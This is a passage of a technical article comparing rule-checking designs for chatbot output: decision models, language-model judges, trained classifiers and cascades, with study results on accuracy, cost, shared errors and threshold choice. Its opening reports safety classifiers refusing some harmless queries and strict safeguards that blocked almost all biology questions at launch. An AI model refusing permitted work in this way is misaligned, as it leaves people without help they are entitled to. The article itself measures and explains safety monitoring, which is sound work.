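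According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the latest version of the classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real use, compared with 0.38% for the first version. It adds about 1% to the compute used, down from 23.7%.

A refusal rate also depends on how cautious the owner wants to be. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with deliberately strict safeguards, which triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, because it is an upper limit, counts sessions instead of queries, and includes harmful requests. But the same safeguards blocked almost all biology questions at launch, so the method doesn't guarantee a low refusal rate.

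### Decision models against language-model judges

A decision model receives a text with a list of questions and returns a probability for each permitted answer. Like a critic, it can apply a new rule without retraining, but it costs far less to run because it generates no text. One example is Jev, from the company TypeSafe, which Mazzoni and Failla tested on Reddit comments. Another is Decider, which Perplexity built from an ordinary language model, Qwen3.8 27B, by replacing the layer that generates text with one that outputs decisions and training the result on about 626,000 examples.

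Rao and Callison-Burch compared both with three language-model judges in September and October 2026. The judges were again GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all among their makers' faster and cheaper models. All five models judged the same 5,003 text-criterion pairs from the study's nine panels of human-labelled texts. Two panels use yes-or-no questions, such as whether a chemistry answer mentions a required point. The other seven mostly use rating scales with three to five levels. All the models received the same criteria, with no examples and no tuning.

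Here is the accuracy on five of the nine panels, with the cost and time for all nine, when the language models judged one criterion per call:

| | Jev | Decider | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers, yes or no | 81.0% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| Health chatbot replies, yes or no | 77.1% | 75.4% | 70.4% | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Single turns of dialogue, 3 levels | 56.2% | 50.1% | 57.7% | 60.6% | 59.5% |
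| Assistant replies, 5 levels | 48.6% | 63.1% | 39.2% | 54.6% | 46.8% |
| Learners' essays, 5 levels | 13.4% | 47.1% | 14.1% | 29.8% | 15.0% |
| Total cost | $0.06 | $0.06 | $1.84 | $20.59 | $4.18 |
| Total time | 29 s | 149 s | 859 s | 950 s | 6,298 s |

Across tests with one criterion per call and tests with all criteria in one call, the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long. Part of the gap comes from paying for the language models' reasoning and explanations, which the decision models don't produce.

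Nine panels and three judges give 27 comparisons for each decision model. With one criterion per call, they came out like this:

| Result for the decision model | Jev | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better than the judge | 4 | 8 |
| Significantly worse | 4 | 5 |
| Within 5 points | 8 | 5 |
| Inconclusive | 11 | 9 |

When the judges received all the criteria in one call, Jev was significantly worse in 3 comparisons and the Decider in 6. Neither more reasoning effort nor more expensive judges from the same three companies changed the overall result. The study included no flagship model, though, so a team that uses one as its critic can't assume that a decision model would match it.

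#### How far the result carries over

"Not significantly worse" can mean that two models are equally good, that they are equally bad, or that the sample was too small to show a difference. On the essays, Jev, Luna and DeepSeek each matched the human rating about one time in seven, while one trained rater matched the other about half the time. On the assistant replies, a program that gave every reply the same rating would have scored 60%, more than any of the judges except the Decider. The Decider's training data included ratings from that collection, which may explain its lead there.

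Both decision models did well on the yes-or-no panels, which are the closest to a critic's work. But the panels' criteria mostly test whether something is present, and they don't form a policy in which one rule suspends another. TypeSafe itself warns that Jev may read negation and the scope of a statement too literally. On Reddit's community rules, Jev wrongly rejected roughly a third of the acceptable comments, even when it also had precedents.

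Wording also affects the accuracy of decision models. Rao and Callison-Burch added a fixed instruction that defined "met" and "not met", which raised Jev's accuracy on the chemistry answers by 10.7 points but lowered the Decider's accuracy on the health replies by 7.6 points.

Decision models seem more consistent from run to run. Over five runs, Jev changed its verdict on only about 3% of the chemistry criteria, and the Decider gave identical answers in two runs a few minutes apart. In a small repeat check on the rating panels, Luna gave the same answer on 71 of 82 items. The tasks differed, so these results allow only a rough comparison of Jev and Luna.

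Their probabilities are also useful, within limits. On the yes-or-no panels, Jev's stated probabilities were off by about 6 to 10 percentage points on average, and the Decider's by about 8 on chemistry and 15 on health. On the essays, neither model's confidence helped distinguish its right ratings from its wrong ones. Any confidence threshold therefore needs to be tested separately for each rule.

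### The same mistakes

A decision model answers at once and a language model reasons first, but the two can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 verdicts on each rating panel that Jev, a decision model, had got wrong with the most confidence, 84 in all. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and 242 of them (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer. A second check by one of these language models would therefore have caught few of these mistakes.

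Some of that agreement would happen even if the models' errors were unrelated. Suppose human raters give an essay's grammar a 4 and Jev gives it a 2. If Luna often gives a 2 to essays that people rate 4, it may well do so here too, regardless of Jev's rating. The researchers therefore counted how often each language model gave that particular wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and human rating. Based on those counts, unrelated errors would match in 50.3% of cases.

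The language models also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's confident mistakes, against an expected 47.9%, though on the essays they repeated its mistakes no more often than expected. More expensive models showed the same pattern. They repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident mistakes on the rating panels and 32 of 36 on the yes-or-no health criteria, where about 9 would be expected.

Some of these apparent mistakes may be due to doubtful labels. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts with several human raters, 62 were on texts where the raters disagreed. But the models also repeated errors where the raters were unanimous, so doubtful labels can't be the whole explanation. The models may have learned from similar data, read the criteria too literally, or lacked a convention that the raters knew but the criteria omitted. The study can't separate these causes. A missing convention is the easiest to fix,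 because whoever owns the rule can write it down.

### What a cascade can gain

A **cascade** uses a checker that needs little compute for the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a checker that needs more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a common form with two thresholds. The first checker is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal state of the model writing the draft, and the second is a prompted language model. The software passes the draft if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and rejects it if the score is above the upper one. Drafts with scores in between go to the language model, so moving the thresholds apart uses more compute.

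Suppose the blender shop puts a decision model in front of its critic, with these invented figures:

- The decision model costs $0.0001 per reply and is right 88% of the time.
- The critic costs $0.01 per reply and is right 90% of the time.
- Of 10,000 replies, the decision model is confident about 8,000 and gets 7,600 of those right. The other 2,000 go to the critic.

The critic alone would cost $100. The cascade costs $1 for the decision model and $20 for the critic, or $21.

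The cascade's accuracy depends on where the critic makes its 1,000 mistakes. If these are unrelated to the decision model's mistakes, they are spread evenly, with 800 among the confident cases and 200 among the uncertain ones. The cascade then makes 600 mistakes, 400 by the decision model on the confident cases and 200 by the critic on the uncertain ones. This makes it 94% accurate, 4 points better than the critic alone.

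Now suppose the critic would repeat 380 (95%) of the decision model's 400 confident mistakes and make only 40 other mistakes among the confident cases. The remaining 580 of the critic's 1,000 mistakes would then be on the uncertain replies.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision model's mistakes on the 8,000 it keeps | 400 | 400 |
| Critic's mistakes on the 2,000 it receives | 200 | 580 |
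| Cascade's accuracy | 94.0% | 90.2% |
| Critic's accuracy alone | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The cost is $21 in both cases, but the gain in accuracy has almost vanished. On the uncertain replies the cascade simply uses the critic's verdict, so only the replies that the decision model keeps can make a difference:

gain over the critic = (kept replies that only the decision model gets right − kept replies that only the critic gets right) ÷ all replies

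This is (760 − 360) ÷ 10,000, or 4 percentage points, if the mistakes are unrelated, and (40 − 20) ÷ 10,000, or 0.2 percentage points, if they are shared.

Real cascades behaved much more like the second case. Rao and Callison-Burch replayed their recorded verdicts as cascades and compared each with the best single judge on the same panel. With Jev first and one of the cheap language models second, no cascade gained more than 2.7 points. Even that figure is optimistic, because they chose the threshold on the same texts they scored. When they chose the threshold on half the texts and tested it on the other half, the largest gain in the main runs was 1.5 points, and the cascade did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine panels. With more expensive models as the second stage, the largest gain over the best single judge from either price range was 1.7 points.

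Cascades that ran the Decider first and cheap language models second gained at most 1.7 points, partly because the Decider was already the best single judge on most panels and the second stage had little to add.

In the main runs, a Jev-first cascade could match the best language model for less than half its cost on seven of the nine panels. A team that is satisfied with its critic's accuracy but wants to spend less has a good reason to build one.

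#### When the first checker can only pass or escalate

In the design OpenAI uses for biology and self-harm, the first checker sends the replies it flags to the critic and never rejects any itself. Suppose the shop's first checker flags 98% of violating replies and 10% of sound ones, and the critic, as before, catches 90% of violations and falsely rejects 5% of sound replies. If 200 of 10,000 replies are violations, the first checker sends 196 violating and 980 sound replies to the critic. The bill falls from $100 to about $13.

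If the two checkers' errors are unrelated, the cascade catches 176 violations, four fewer than the critic alone, and its false rejections fall from 490 to 49. But if the first checker flags every sound reply that the critic would wrongly reject, all 490 are still rejected. The cascade costs less to run in both cases, but the reduction in false rejections has to be measured. The four violations that the first checker passes never reach the critic, so the first checker must have a very low miss rate.

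The first checker also limits how much compute the system can save, because it runs on all the traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier two-stage version of its system in which the first classifier needed about a third as much compute as the second to check the same text. It passed on only about 10% of the traffic but still accounted for 77% of the total compute. A decision model or a probe is therefore a better first stage than a slightly smaller critic.

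### Which design fits

A critic is the sensible choice for the blender shop. The shop checks 10,000 replies a month against five rules, which takes 50,000 verdicts. At the average prices in the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, these would cost about $18 a month with Luna and under $1 with Jev. Saving $17 isn't worth losing the explanations, which the chatbot needs to revise replies and the staff need to review them. A critic also makes sense for any team with modest traffic, rules that change often, or exceptions that need careful reading.

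For a large platform, checking fifty million posts a month against five rules would cost about $92,000 with Luna and $3,200 with Jev. If the rules are short and independent, and each concerns whether something is present, a decision model is worth testing first. Software can call a critic to explain the rejections, but the critic is a different model, so its explanation may not match the reason for the verdict.

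A trained classifier makes sense when the rules have been stable for a long time, the volume is high and the platform already has tens of thousands of good labels. It is also the natural choice when the check must run on every word as a chatbot writes it. If real violations are too rare or too dangerous to collect, the owner can generate examples from the rules, as Anthropic does. The owner still needs some real drafts for testing, and should expect to retrain the classifier when either the rules or the drafts change.

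A company that handles many customers' policies, or that can't send drafts to an outside service, could run a small model trained to read policies, such as DynaGuard or gpt-oss-safeguard. Neither is a safe choice for long policies full of exceptions unless the company has tested it on those exact policies.

A cascade is worth building when the critic is accurate enough but too slow or expensive to run on everything. Before building one to improve accuracy, the team can run both checkers on the same few hundred labelled drafts and look at those the first checker would decide without the critic. If the critic corrects few of the first checker's mistakes on these drafts and makes few new ones, the cascade will save money but do little to improve accuracy. Better accuracy would then require clearer rules, or a person to read some of the drafts on which both checkers agree.
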